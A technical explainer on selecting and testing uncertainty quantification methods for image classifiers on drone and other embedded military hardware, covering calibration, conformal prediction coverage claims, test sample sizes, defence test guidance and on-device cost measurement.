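# Choosing uncertainty quantification methods for classifiers on embedded military hardware

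## What the classifier must report and what the hardware allows

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a radar image, to one class from a fixed list. Uncertainty quantification methods estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. Military researchers have worked for decades on classifiers for vehicles and other targets, under the name automatic target recognition. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists the field's aims as better intelligence, less collateral damage, less friendly fire, and platforms that can operate autonomously. Much of this software has to run on embedded hardware, meaning a small computer inside the drone, sensor or vehicle. The uncertainty method must share that computer's time, memory and battery with the classifier.

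The running example is an invented drone that photographs vehicles from the air. Its classifier sorts each image into one of six classes: tank, infantry fighting vehicle, self-propelled gun, military truck, civilian truck and ambulance. Some mistakes are much more serious than others. Confusing a tank with a self-propelled gun may change little, but an ambulance labelled as a military truck may be attacked. The user therefore needs to know how far to trust each label.

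### From image to score

Almost all current image classifiers are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic whose coefficients, the weights, a developer has tuned on labelled examples. One run of an input through the network is a forward pass. It ends with one number per class, the logit, which is higher the better the class fits. A last step, the softmax function, turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into positive scores that add up to one:

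score of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose one image gets a logit of 4 for military truck, 2.5 for civilian truck, 1 for ambulance, 0 for both tank and infantry fighting vehicle, and −1 for self-propelled gun. The softmax scores are then about 76% for military truck, 17% for civilian truck, 4% for ambulance and 3% for the other three classes combined.

These numbers look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't tie them to how often the label is right. Doubling every logit leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the top score from 76% to 95%. Training sets the scale of the logits and tends to increase it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains why. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the score given to the true label. Once the network gets nearly all its training images right, training keeps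 reducing the penalty by raising those scores further. In one of the paper's experiments, on a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the error on test images dropped from 29% to 27% during a phase in which the penalty on those same images got worse, meaning that the probabilities deteriorated even as the labels improved. Jacobs, in *Enabling Confidence in AI*, a presentation for the US defence research agency DARPA, calls such output probabilities "notional".

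What a user would like is calibrated confidence: stated probabilities that match observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

P(label is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If the drone labels 100 vehicles at 80% confidence each, about 80 of the labels should be right.

Networks can state too much confidence or too little. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer designs on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and found that the newer ones tend to state too little confidence on familiar data. The newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its gap was only 3.8 points. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a network's accuracy how well calibrated it is,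 or whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

Unfamiliar inputs are a harder case. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. These networks are piecewise linear, so along a straight line away from the training data, the gaps between logits almost always end up growing with distance, and softmax turns a wide gap into a score near 100%. Photographs can't be infinitely far from the training data, because pixel values have a fixed range. Even so, given this result, there is no reason to expect a score to drop merely because the input is unfamiliar.

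### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, so more training data would not remove it. At long range and through haze, for example, a military truck and a civilian truck may appear as the same dozen grey pixels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. If the training images contain no ambulance of a newly introduced type, the network has little basis for recognising one. The drone can reduce the first kind of uncertainty by flying closer, but reducing the second requires training images of the new ambulance, and caution is needed until they are available.

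In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the features it uses. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a thermal camera on the drone might separate two trucks that look identical in visible light.

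More training data reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they are informative about the inputs in question. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple construction in which inputs come from two places. All the training data come from place 0, where labels are coin flips, while at place 1 the label equals a hidden bit. No quantity of data from place 0 carries any information about that bit, so the uncertainty about place 1 stays at one full bit, but a single observation there removes it. In a less extreme military case, ten thousand more photographs taken from a low angle may add almost nothing about how the same vehicles look from directly above. Someone judging a training set should therefore check where the images came from before considering how many there are.

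### Prediction sets and what they promise

A classifier can also output a prediction set, the list of labels it does not rule out for an input. For a half-hidden vehicle, the drone might return "military truck or civilian truck", and its rules could then require abstention (declining to give a single label). Coverage is the share of inputs whose true label is in the prediction set. If the drone meets 1,000 vehicles and the prediction set includes the true label for 900 of them, coverage is 90%.

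Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, state the usual target as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new input, Y its true label, C(X) the prediction set and α the error rate the user accepts, for instance 0.1. This is marginal coverage: an average over all inputs, with no promise for any one class or situation. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, and the sets omit the true label for 12 of those and for 88 of the other 980. Marginal coverage is exactly 90%. Coverage for ambulances is 40%.

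This kind of guarantee requires an assumption linking past images to future ones. The past images are the calibration set, labelled examples kept out of training and used to set a threshold. The assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new input would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, as are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. For example, the images are exchangeable if a tester shuffles all the photographs from one exercise and deals out some for calibration and the rest for testing. If an enemy repaints vehicles after learning which ones the drone misses, new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

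Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to calibrate a system and the data it meets in use, as when a drone calibrated on summer photographs flies over snow. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described the best-known military case in 2021, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recogniser worked from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It was then given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said that accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent" while the stated confidence was 90%. He gave these figures orally, without published data to support them, but controlled experiments also show shift causing overconfidence. Hekler and colleagues found that it generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in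 every design they tested, though only slightly in the newer ones.

Weather can reduce accuracy as much as viewing angle can. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, the US targeting platform Maven's identifications were correct roughly 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time overall.

Test data can hide the problem. MSTAR, the standard public collection of radar images for this work, has ten vehicle classes. In the usual split, developers train on images taken at a depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down) of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15, a very small shift. Harder tests use angles of 30 and 45 degrees, other variants of the same vehicle, or targets with up to half their area hidden. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf warn that the backgrounds in MSTAR correlate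 so strongly with the targets that an algorithm can reach high recognition rates even with the target removed from the image. A network that relies on the background may appear well calibrated on such data and lose that calibration when the background changes.

### Why the computing happens on board

A data centre could easily run any uncertainty method, but a drone in combat often cannot connect to one. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* notes that enemies can jam or exploit the links that external computing depends on. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) says that Russia and Ukraine want AI on drones partly to get round jamming.

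Delay is a second reason. *Why countering drones is the ultimate stress test for on-device AI* (Liao, 2026) reports that a system that has to react in milliseconds cannot wait for a reply from a distant server. The Observation Post's newsletter article *Edge AI on the Battlefield* (2026) puts the delay over a satellite link at roughly 250 ms, in which time a truck at 60 km/h moves about four metres. Radio emissions are a third reason, because a transmitter can give away its position. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* (2026) reports that the Swedish company has built a half-kilogram interceptor that works in radio silence and can operate without a datalink.

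On-board computers range over several orders of magnitude in power, and three classes cover most of the range.

The smallest hardware option is the microcontroller, a single cheap chip that typically draws milliwatts and often has less than a megabyte of working memory. It suits a battery-powered ground sensor that listens for engines. In *Trustworthy AI at the Edge Using Stochastic Computing*, Khoram (2023) names two obstacles to uncertainty quantification on low-power hardware. Power is scarce, and many methods need random numbers generated quickly. Researchers have nonetheless made uncertainty quantification methods fit on microcontrollers, and *TCUQ* (2025) compares several of them within those chips' limits.

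The next class of hardware is the module of about ten watts, a computer on a small card with a graphics processor or another accelerator. According to GovAI, Nvidia's Jetson family is the most widely fielded, including among US adversaries. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes a Swedish startup's attack drone that picks its targets on such a module without human input or external communications. A wrong label on this class of device can kill civilians. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian drone carrying a Jetson Orin chose its own target on 6 July and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

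A vehicle-mounted computer gets its power from the engine and can use one hundred to several hundred watts, with gigabytes of memory. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), a vendor's data sheet, describes software that trains and runs models on ruggedised servers, in command vehicles or on laptops, without a cloud connection.

### Five families of method

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Each network scores the image. The average of their scores is the ensemble's answer, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty.

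Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, trained with a technique called dropout that sets randomly chosen units to zero. Dropout stays on in the field, so repeated passes over the same image can give different answers, and their variability serves as the uncertainty estimate.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution in place of each fixed weight. For each image, the software usually draws several sets of weights and averages the outputs. Khoram describes such a network as a virtual ensemble of infinitely many networks.

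In a single pass, an evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities. These parameters represent the evidence for each class, and a small total indicates high epistemic uncertainty.

Conformal prediction works with any classifier. It uses a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits an input according to the model. The method computes this score for the true label of each calibration image and sets a threshold from those scores. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, the set's marginal coverage is at least the level the user chose.

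### The drone's budget

The invented drone carries a ten-watt module. Its figures, also invented, are these:

| Quantity | Needed | Limit or stock |
|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 6 ms for one forward pass | 20 ms |
| Energy per image, at 10 W | 60 mJ for one forward pass | 200 mJ |
| Memory | 12 MB for the network | 40 MB |
| Calibration set | – | 500 labelled images |

The energy figures follow from the times, since 10 watts for 6 ms is 0.06 joules. For comparison, InternetUA's *Новий штучний інтелект для дронів відстежує до 16 цілей без допомоги оператора* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Teledyne FLIR quotes about 10 ms per processing cycle for a real airborne system that detects, classifies and tracks ground objects.

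The drone can run three forward passes in a row, which take 18 ms and 180 mJ, but not a fourth, which would bring the total to 24 ms and 240 mJ. Memory also limits it to three separate networks, which fill 36 MB, because four would need 48 MB. Real hardware seldom scales this neatly, so a developer has to measure time, energy and memory use on the device itself. The 500 calibration images come to about 83 per class if all six classes are equally common, but to far fewer for ambulances if they are as rare in the calibration set as on the road.

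## Stating a claim about uncertainty that a tester can check

A checkable claim about uncertainty specifies an event whose frequency a tester can count, the inputs to test on, and how many failures would refute the claim. The requirement "the system shall report its uncertainty" specifies none of these, so the drone's developer could meet it by printing the top softmax score, or any other number, beside each label. The choice of event depends on what people or software will do with the number.

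### What the output is for

Suppose an analyst has time to look at 50 of the day's 1,000 images and wants the most doubtful ones. Only the order of the uncertainty scores matters here, so squaring every score would not change which images the analyst sees. A suitable claim is that those 50 images include at least half of the classifier's wrong labels, which a tester can check by counting the wrong labels among the 50 and among all 1,000.

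A claim about abstention must state both the error rate among the images the drone labels by itself and the share of all images that it labels. Without the second number, a drone that always abstained would pass. Coverage can't replace either number. For example, if the drone gives 700 of 1,000 images a single label, 90 of them wrong, and lists all six classes for the other 300, coverage is 91% because a list of all six classes always includes the correct one. Yet 13% of the single labels are wrong.

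Sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors into one estimate, places the strictest demands on the probabilities because the software does arithmetic with them. Suppose a camera gives 80% for military truck and 20% for civilian truck, and a radar gives the same. If the two types are equally common and the sensors err independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the two sensors' odds, each 4 to 1, to get 16 to 1, or 94%. Now suppose the camera's labels at 80% are right only 60% of the time. The camera's true odds are then 1.5 to 1, the combined odds are 6 to 1, and the fused label is right 86% of the time, so the error rate is 14% instead of the stated 6%.

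Fusion therefore needs calibrated confidence for every class. Testing this calibration takes many images at each confidence level, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier may easily get as few as 72 or as many as 88 labels right out of 100 that it gives 80% confidence.

### Six claims in rough order of strength

| Claim | Assumes | Averages over | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% of prediction sets contained the true label on one test set | Correct labels for the test images | Those images only | A recount |
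| Marginal coverage of at least 90% | Exchangeability | New inputs and possible calibration sets | Average coverage below 90% over many fresh calibrations |
| Coverage of at least 90% for this one calibrated system, with 95% confidence | Independent draws from one unchanging source | New inputs, with the threshold fixed | Too many misses on fresh test images |
| Coverage of at least 90% in each class | The same, within each class | New inputs of that class | Too many misses in any one class |
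| Long-run coverage of 90% on any data sequence | True labels arriving after the predictions, but nothing about the data | Time | A long sequence with more misses than the stated margin allows |
| Coverage of at least 90% under every perturbation within a radius | Exchangeable clean images, and no change larger than the radius | Clean inputs, with the worst change to each | Harmful changes within the radius on too many images |

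Marginal coverage is an average over the calibration sets that the developer could have drawn, so it guarantees less about any one drone than its buyer might think. With 500 calibration images and a 90% target, a conformal system's true coverage varies between calibrations. If no two scores tie, it follows a Beta(451, 50) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibrations therefore produce a drone with coverage below 90%, and about 7% produce one below 88%. All of these drones are consistent with the marginal claim. A tester with a single drone needs a claim about that drone's coverage with its threshold already set. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss this as training-conditional coverage.

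Coverage per class implies marginal coverage for any mix of classes. If the share of ambulances on the road doubles, the claim still holds, provided that the ambulances look the same as before.

Long-run coverage does not fit the order of strength. It holds even if an enemy chooses the inputs, but it implies nothing about any one image or day. A drone could list all six classes for nine images, return an empty set for the tenth, and repeat. Its long-run coverage would be 90% on any sequence of images, even though it never used them.

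A tester can refute a claim of coverage within a radius by successfully attacking enough images. Failed attacks are only weak evidence for the claim, because the tester cannot try every possible change. The claim therefore needs a mathematical proof, and the tester must check that the proof's assumptions fit the device and the enemy. For example, a camouflage net may change far more pixels than the radius allows.

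A system can meet any of these coverage claims by always listing every class, so a coverage requirement must also limit the size of the sets.

### How many cases a test needs

The simplest test allows no misses. If the true coverage is 90% or lower, the chance that n independent cases all succeed is at most 0.9ⁿ. To keep that chance to 5%, the tester needs

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

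and therefore 29 cases. The same formula gives 59 cases for 95% coverage and 299 for 99%. The "95% confidence" of such a test describes the procedure: a system that falls short would pass at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular drone is good.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. A system with 95% coverage has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 cases without a miss, even though the claim under test is 90% coverage. If the test uses 200 cases and allows up to 12 misses, the same system passes 80% of the time, while a system with exactly 90% coverage passes 3% of the time. The tester has to fix the number of cases and the number of allowed misses in advance, because adding images until the result looks right would invalidate the confidence level.

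If the claim must hold in each of the six classes, the tester needs 29 cases per class, or 174 in all. If the drone passes only when all six classes pass, the tester does not need to correct for running six tests, because a drone with a deficient class has at most a 5% chance of passing that class's test.

The tester needs more cases per class when approving classes one by one, so that a drone might enter service for trucks but not for ambulances. If all six classes had exactly 90% coverage, there would be a 25% chance of at least one passing. To hold that chance to 5%, the tester needs 46 cases per class.

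| Coverage to show | One claim | Six classes, all must pass | Six classes, approved one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 174 | 276 |
| 95% | 59 | 354 | 564 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,794 | 2,862 |

These totals again allow no misses. Even a drone with 99% coverage in every class would have only a 17% chance of completing the 174 cases without a miss.

Rare classes make random sampling slow. If ambulances make up 2% of traffic, a tester has to photograph about 1,450 vehicles at random to get 29 ambulances. Seeking out ambulances is quicker and doesn't invalidate a per-class claim. But the unweighted average over that test set no longer estimates marginal coverage, so the tester has to reweight the classes to match the expected traffic.

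Video makes it easy to overcount. At 30 frames per second, ten seconds of one truck yield 300 frames, enough on paper to show 99% coverage. Suppose the classifier fails on 30% of trucks and, when it fails, does so in every frame. Its coverage is 70%, and it has a 70% chance of passing. A common correction computes an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m the number per encounter with a vehicle, and ρ the correlation between misses within an encounter. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 frames of one truck count as two cases. The same number of frames spread over 30 encounters counts as about 55.

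Since ρ is rarely known in advance, it is safer to count encounters and pick one frame at random from each. If the claim concerns trucks in general, the encounters must also involve different trucks, places and days.

A requirement for the invented drone could then read as follows:

> In each of the six classes, the prediction set shall contain the true label for at least 90% of vehicles photographed in summer daylight at ranges of 300 to 1,500 metres. The sets shall contain at most two labels on average. The tester shall run the final software on the drone's own module, using one random frame from each of 200 independent encounters per class. The vehicles and sites shall not appear in the developer's data. The drone passes on coverage if no class has more than 12 misses.

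A drone with 97% coverage in every class would pass the coverage test about 95% of the time. The test requires 1,200 encounters, on top of the 500 calibration images. A programme that cannot run that many encounters has to claim less, for instance by making a separate claim only for ambulances.

### What official guidance requires

Official texts support parts of such a requirement, but each project must set the central number itself. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing, which evaluates systems under realistic conditions. Test strategies must include metrics such as accuracy, precision (the share of positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives the system finds). None of these metrics uses the stated confidence, so a drone that reported 99% confidence in every label would score the same as one that gave the same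 labels with 60% confidence. The manual's procedures do not require calibration or coverage, but they do require programmes to explain how they will derive further metrics for the mission, and a coverage claim would fit there.

The manual also requires testers to withhold an independent test set from the developers and to include unfamiliar examples in it. "Independent" means the set shares no instance with the developers' data. Neighbouring video frames are separate instances, so a test set could satisfy this rule and still consist of near-copies of the training images. The test plan therefore needs a separate clause requiring statistical independence.

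The section on classification metrics in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes measures that combine precision and recall, and curves that plot true positives against false positives, but no measure of calibration. The guidebook also warns that the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system around it. A buyer who wants to test coverage should therefore write access to the prediction sets into the contract.

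The Department of Defense does use the relevant statistics elsewhere. Its *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025), which deals with simulations, covers validation of predicted probabilities and methods for uncertainty quantification. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* followed in September 2025.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It says models "should" provide measures of uncertainty that the various stakeholders can understand. Performance targets "must" be clear, and projects must demonstrate that they meet them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. On a plain reading, a developer may omit uncertainty reporting, but a project that adopts 90% coverage as a performance target has to produce evidence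 that it meets that target.

Several other rules in the directive match clauses of the drone's requirement. Projects must describe the operating context, including the distributions of training and test data. They must demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs outside that context and analyse any difference between the test and final hardware. The directive sets no coverage level or sample size. The ministry describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state" that projects may not yet reach.

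The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, calls for evidence of performance under operationally representative conditions. The UK's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners. *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, describes the handbook's templates for model cards, which are short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A coverage claim and its test result would belong on a model card.

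NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the British directive appeared, as the Ministry of Defence reported in November 2024. An AI handbook from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), written for NATO commands among others, recommends human oversight and rigorous validation in general terms.

### Reed's thresholds

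*Uncertainty Quantification* (Reed, 2023) proposed a US military standard under which every piece of information in a military digital system would carry a quantified uncertainty as metadata, whether or not the system used AI. For example, a device that reads fault codes on an F-16 would tag each reading with its uncertainty, so that software forecasting repairs across the fleet could account for it. Commanders would set minimum levels of certainty for different kinds of action. The proposal was the personal view of Reed, an Air Force major, not official policy.

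Reed illustrates the idea with a catalogue of objects in space. Software matches infrared data to a known space vehicle. If the match is more than 95% certain, the software may update the catalogue automatically. If the certainty is between 75% and 95%, the software may either look for a match in signals intelligence that is more than 75% certain or send the case to a human.

This rule would be easy to program, but Reed never defines which probability "certainty" means. If it means the softmax score, the developer can change the outcome by rescaling the logits. Slightly more than doubling them would move the military truck scored at 76% from human review to automatic action. If certainty means the coverage of a prediction set, single labels can be wrong more often than the figure suggests, as with the drone that had 91% coverage and 13% wrong labels. Certainty could also mean the confidence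 level of an acceptance test, but that describes the test procedure rather than any individual match.

The costs of acting show which probability the rule needs. Suppose a human check costs c and always finds the right answer, while a wrong automatic entry costs L. If the match is right with probability p, automatic action is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × L < c, or p > 1 − c/L.

A 95% threshold is therefore right when an error is 20 times as bad as a check. That may be reasonable for a catalogue entry, which someone can correct later. For a label that could lead to an attack on an ambulance, an error is so much worse than a check that the threshold comes close to 100%. Reed also wants the boundary to be set by how critical the action is. The calculation works only if p is calibrated, meaning that it equals the fraction of such matches that turn out to be right.

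Reed's mathematics for combining uncertainties fits classifiers poorly. It comes from the science of measurement and has the form

y ± u(y) = f(x₁ ± u₁, …, xₙ ± uₙ)

where each u is the uncertainty of an input or of the output. This suits quantities such as distance or temperature, but no value lies "5% away" from the label "ambulance". Labels combine through probabilities, as in the example of the camera and the radar, and the result depends on whether the sources err independently. Two matches at 80% justified 94% there. If both rest on the same outdated record, the second adds nothing. Reed leaves the choice of formulas to further study and accepts that uncertainty carried through a very complex system may grow until the number is useless.

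Reed also cites research showing that people misjudge even well-calibrated probabilities, and suggests that operators might get verbal estimates like those intelligence agencies use. A tester could check those too if the standard assigned each phrase a numerical range.

Adding these fields to each tag can repair the proposal: the event that the probability refers to, the conditions under which it holds, the data used for calibration, and the test result. The 95% rule would then depend on a claim such as "for satellites in low orbit, at least 95% of the matches that this sensor and software report above 95% are right". A tester could support this claim at 95% confidence by checking 59 independent matches from that group and finding no errors.

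## Measuring what each method costs on the device

Calculations can rule out methods that are far too slow for the drone, but showing that a method fits requires measuring the final software on the drone's own module.

### The measuring procedure

The developer first fixes the power mode. Ten-watt modules usually offer several modes, which cap the clock speed and the number of active cores, so a measured time is hard to interpret unless the power mode is reported with it.

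Next, the developer compiles the model exactly as the drone will carry it, with the same number format, image size and number of images per run. An unexplained difference in timing may mean that the setups differed. *Benchmarking ResNet50 for Image Classification on Diverse Hardware Platforms* (Hasnain and Dunkel, 2024) reports times for a common classifier on an Intel mini-computer mounted on a drone. The version that detects wildfires took 316 ms per image, and the version that sorts Martian terrain took 580 ms. The paper attributes the difference to the number of classes, which was 2 for wildfires and 19 for terrain. But 17 more classes add only about 35,000 multiplications to the roughly four billion that this network needs for an image of standard size, so something else probably differed.

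The developer then records four numbers: median latency, worst latency, peak memory and energy per image. The median alone can hide missed deadlines. If one image in a hundred takes 25 ms, a drone that handles 30 images per second misses its 20 ms limit about every three seconds. The zero-failure formula for coverage tests also applies to deadlines. By that formula, 299 independent runs without a miss support the claim that at least 99% of images meet the deadline, and a claim of 99.9% requires 2,995 runs. Peak memory includes intermediate results as well as weights. The developer calculates energy by integrating the measured power over the run. Subtracting the idle draw helps to compare methods, but the battery has to supply that power too.

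Finally, the developer repeats the measurements with the module hot, in its real housing, and with the navigation, video and radio software running. If heat lowers the hypothetical drone's clock speed by 10%, three forward passes take 20 ms instead of 18 and leave no margin.

### Costs in forward passes

Let h be the share of a forward pass spent in the last layer. A method that repeats only this layer runs the rest of the network once, so T repetitions take the equivalent of (1 − h) + Th forward passes. The table is based on an assumed h of 1%.

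| Method | Forward passes per image | Networks stored | On the invented drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of M networks | M | M | M = 3: 18 ms, 36 MB; M = 5: 30 ms, 60 MB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, T passes | T | 1 | T = 3: 18 ms; T = 20: 120 ms |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 1 + (T − 1)h | 1 | T = 20: 7.1 ms |
| Last-layer Bayesian correction, S samples | 1 + (S − 1)h, plus a small matrix calculation | 1, plus a matrix | S = 20: just over 7.1 ms |
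| Evidential head | About 1 | 1 | About 6 ms |
| Conformal threshold | About 0 on top of the classifier's own cost | None extra | About 6 ms in all |
| Randomized smoothing, N samples | N | 1 | N = 1,000: 6 s, 60 J |

An ensemble of three members fits the drone's limits of 20 ms, 200 mJ and 40 MB. An ensemble of five exceeds all three limits, using 300 mJ of energy. The conformal threshold needs only one comparison per class. Calibrating it takes 500 forward passes, or about three seconds, and the developer can do this before the flight.

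Typical research settings can require far too much computation for a drone. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses three ensemble members, 20 dropout passes and 20 samples for the last-layer correction. The drone could run the ensemble and the last-layer correction at these settings, but not the dropout passes.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes the overhead of a last-layer correction as negligible, which is true of time, but memory use depends on how the developer stores the matrix that describes the uncertainty of the weights. If the drone's last layer connects 512 features to six classes, it has 3,072 weights. A full matrix then has 3,072² entries and takes 38 MB at four bytes each, too much to fit beside the 12 MB network. A common approximation, the Kronecker form, needs one 512 × 512 matrix and one 6 × 6 matrix, about 1 MB in all. *Evidential Transformation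 Network* used the Kronecker form for a ten-class benchmark but kept only the diagonal for ImageNet because of limited resources.

Sharing weights between ensemble members saves memory but does not necessarily save computation. In a benchmark in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on a software library, a deep ensemble uses four times as much computation as a single network. BatchEnsemble uses exactly as much as the deep ensemble, even though its members share most of their weights.

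### Why operation counts mislead

In the formulas, every forward pass takes the same time. But a processor also spends time fetching weights and intermediate results from memory. Three dropout passes can run as a batch of three copies of the image, so that the processor fetches each weight once and uses it three times. Three ensemble members have different weights, so the processor has to fetch all 36 MB. The two methods may therefore take different amounts of time, even though they need the same number of multiplications.

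Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured such effects on three ARM processors of a kind used in phones and small computers. One method, the probabilistic forward pass, replaces the repeated sampling of a Bayesian network with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance for every value. The table gives times for a batch of ten images on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. A compiler had tuned the ordinary and single-pass versions for each processor.

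| Processor | Ordinary network | Single-pass Bayesian | Ratio | Sampled Bayesian, 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A53 | 4.7 ms | 35.2 ms | 7 | – |
| Cortex-A72 | 0.75 ms | 10.0 ms | 13 | 1,196 ms |
| Cortex-A76 | 0.35 ms | 3.9 ms | 11 | 801 ms |

The single-pass version has twice as many parameters and intermediate values as the ordinary network but takes 7 to 13 times as long to run. On the A72, the ratio was only 3 before tuning, and it rose because the compiler sped up the ordinary network much more. A developer who compared untuned versions would badly underestimate how much slower the Bayesian one is.

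Klein reports that the single-pass method is 119 times as fast as sampling on the A72. Much of this gain may come from the software, because the sampled network ran uncompiled in a research framework. Thirty passes through the tuned ordinary network would take about 23 ms, only a little over twice as long as the single-pass method, plus the time to draw the weights.

Operations that take little time in an ordinary network can take up much of the running time in a Bayesian one. In the tuned single-pass LeNet-5, the first pooling and ReLU layers took 41% of the time, while the two convolutional layers, which do most of the arithmetic, took 17%. Standard software also lacked the operations this method needs, so Klein had to write them. On a module with an accelerator, an unsupported operation may run on the slower main processor instead.

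A method's speed advantage can depend on batch size. Klein also timed a network with ten separate last layers on a shared body. This network took 0.51 ms to process one image on the A72, compared with 1.23 ms for the single-pass Bayesian network. For 128 images, the times were 8 ms and 151 ms, so the advantage grew from a factor of 2.4 to 19. The figures for a batch of one are the relevant ones for a drone that must classify each image as it arrives.

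The ten last layers add only 2.7% to LeNet-5's operations. At a batch size of 128, the network with ten last layers took 16% longer than the ordinary one on the A76 and 3% less time on the A72. Klein's times for an ensemble of ten full networks are ten times those of one network to within rounding, which suggests that they were calculated by multiplication rather than measured by running all ten.

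### Frame rates of an object detector

netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a project report from an Austrian funding programme, compares four versions of YOLO11n, a small network that finds and classifies objects in images. On a server processor without a graphics card, the unmodified detector handled about 21 images per second, the evidential version 19, the ensemble 16 and Monte Carlo dropout fewer than 7. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the plain detector reached about 750 and dropout about 200.

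The ensemble needed little extra computation because it duplicated only parts of the network, so the formula for M full networks does not apply to it. The ranking may hold on a drone, but the frame rates won't, because both tested processors draw far more than ten watts.

The extra computing also brought no benefit in this test. The project trained the detectors mostly on clear-weather driving scenes and tested them on other data, including fog and rain. Using one minus the detector's own confidence as the uncertainty estimate worked better than any of the three added methods. The test covered only one small detector on road scenes, but the result is a good reason to include the unmodified network in every comparison.

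### Conversion to 8-bit numbers

Developers often quantize a network, converting its 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. This cuts the memory for weights by a factor of four and can speed up the arithmetic. Hasnain and Dunkel's networks shrank from about 90 MB to 24 MB, and their running times on the mini-computer fell from 580 to 186 ms and from 316 to 140 ms. If the invented drone's network uses 32-bit weights, five quantized copies would need 15 MB. The five-member ensemble would then fit if each pass took no more than 4 ms.

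Hasnain and Dunkel's networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the paper does not report what happened to their confidence scores. Rounding changes every logit slightly. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the condition under which the top two answers swap places:

(change in runner-up's logit) − (change in top logit) > original gap between them

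Confidence can shift long before that happens. If conversion lowers the image's logit for military truck from 4 to 3.7 and raises its logit for civilian truck from 2.5 to 2.8, the label remains military truck and the accuracy is unchanged. But the score for military truck falls from 76% to 65%, and that for civilian truck rises from 17% to 27%. A rule that lists every label scoring above 20% would then return two labels instead of one.

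Experiments on other kinds of model show that such shifts can be systematic. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that 4-bit conversion increased the calibration error of language models and had the largest effect on inputs about which they were already uncertain. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that, among models that link images with text, quantisation tended to improve calibration in those trained on curated data and worsen it in those trained on noisy web data.

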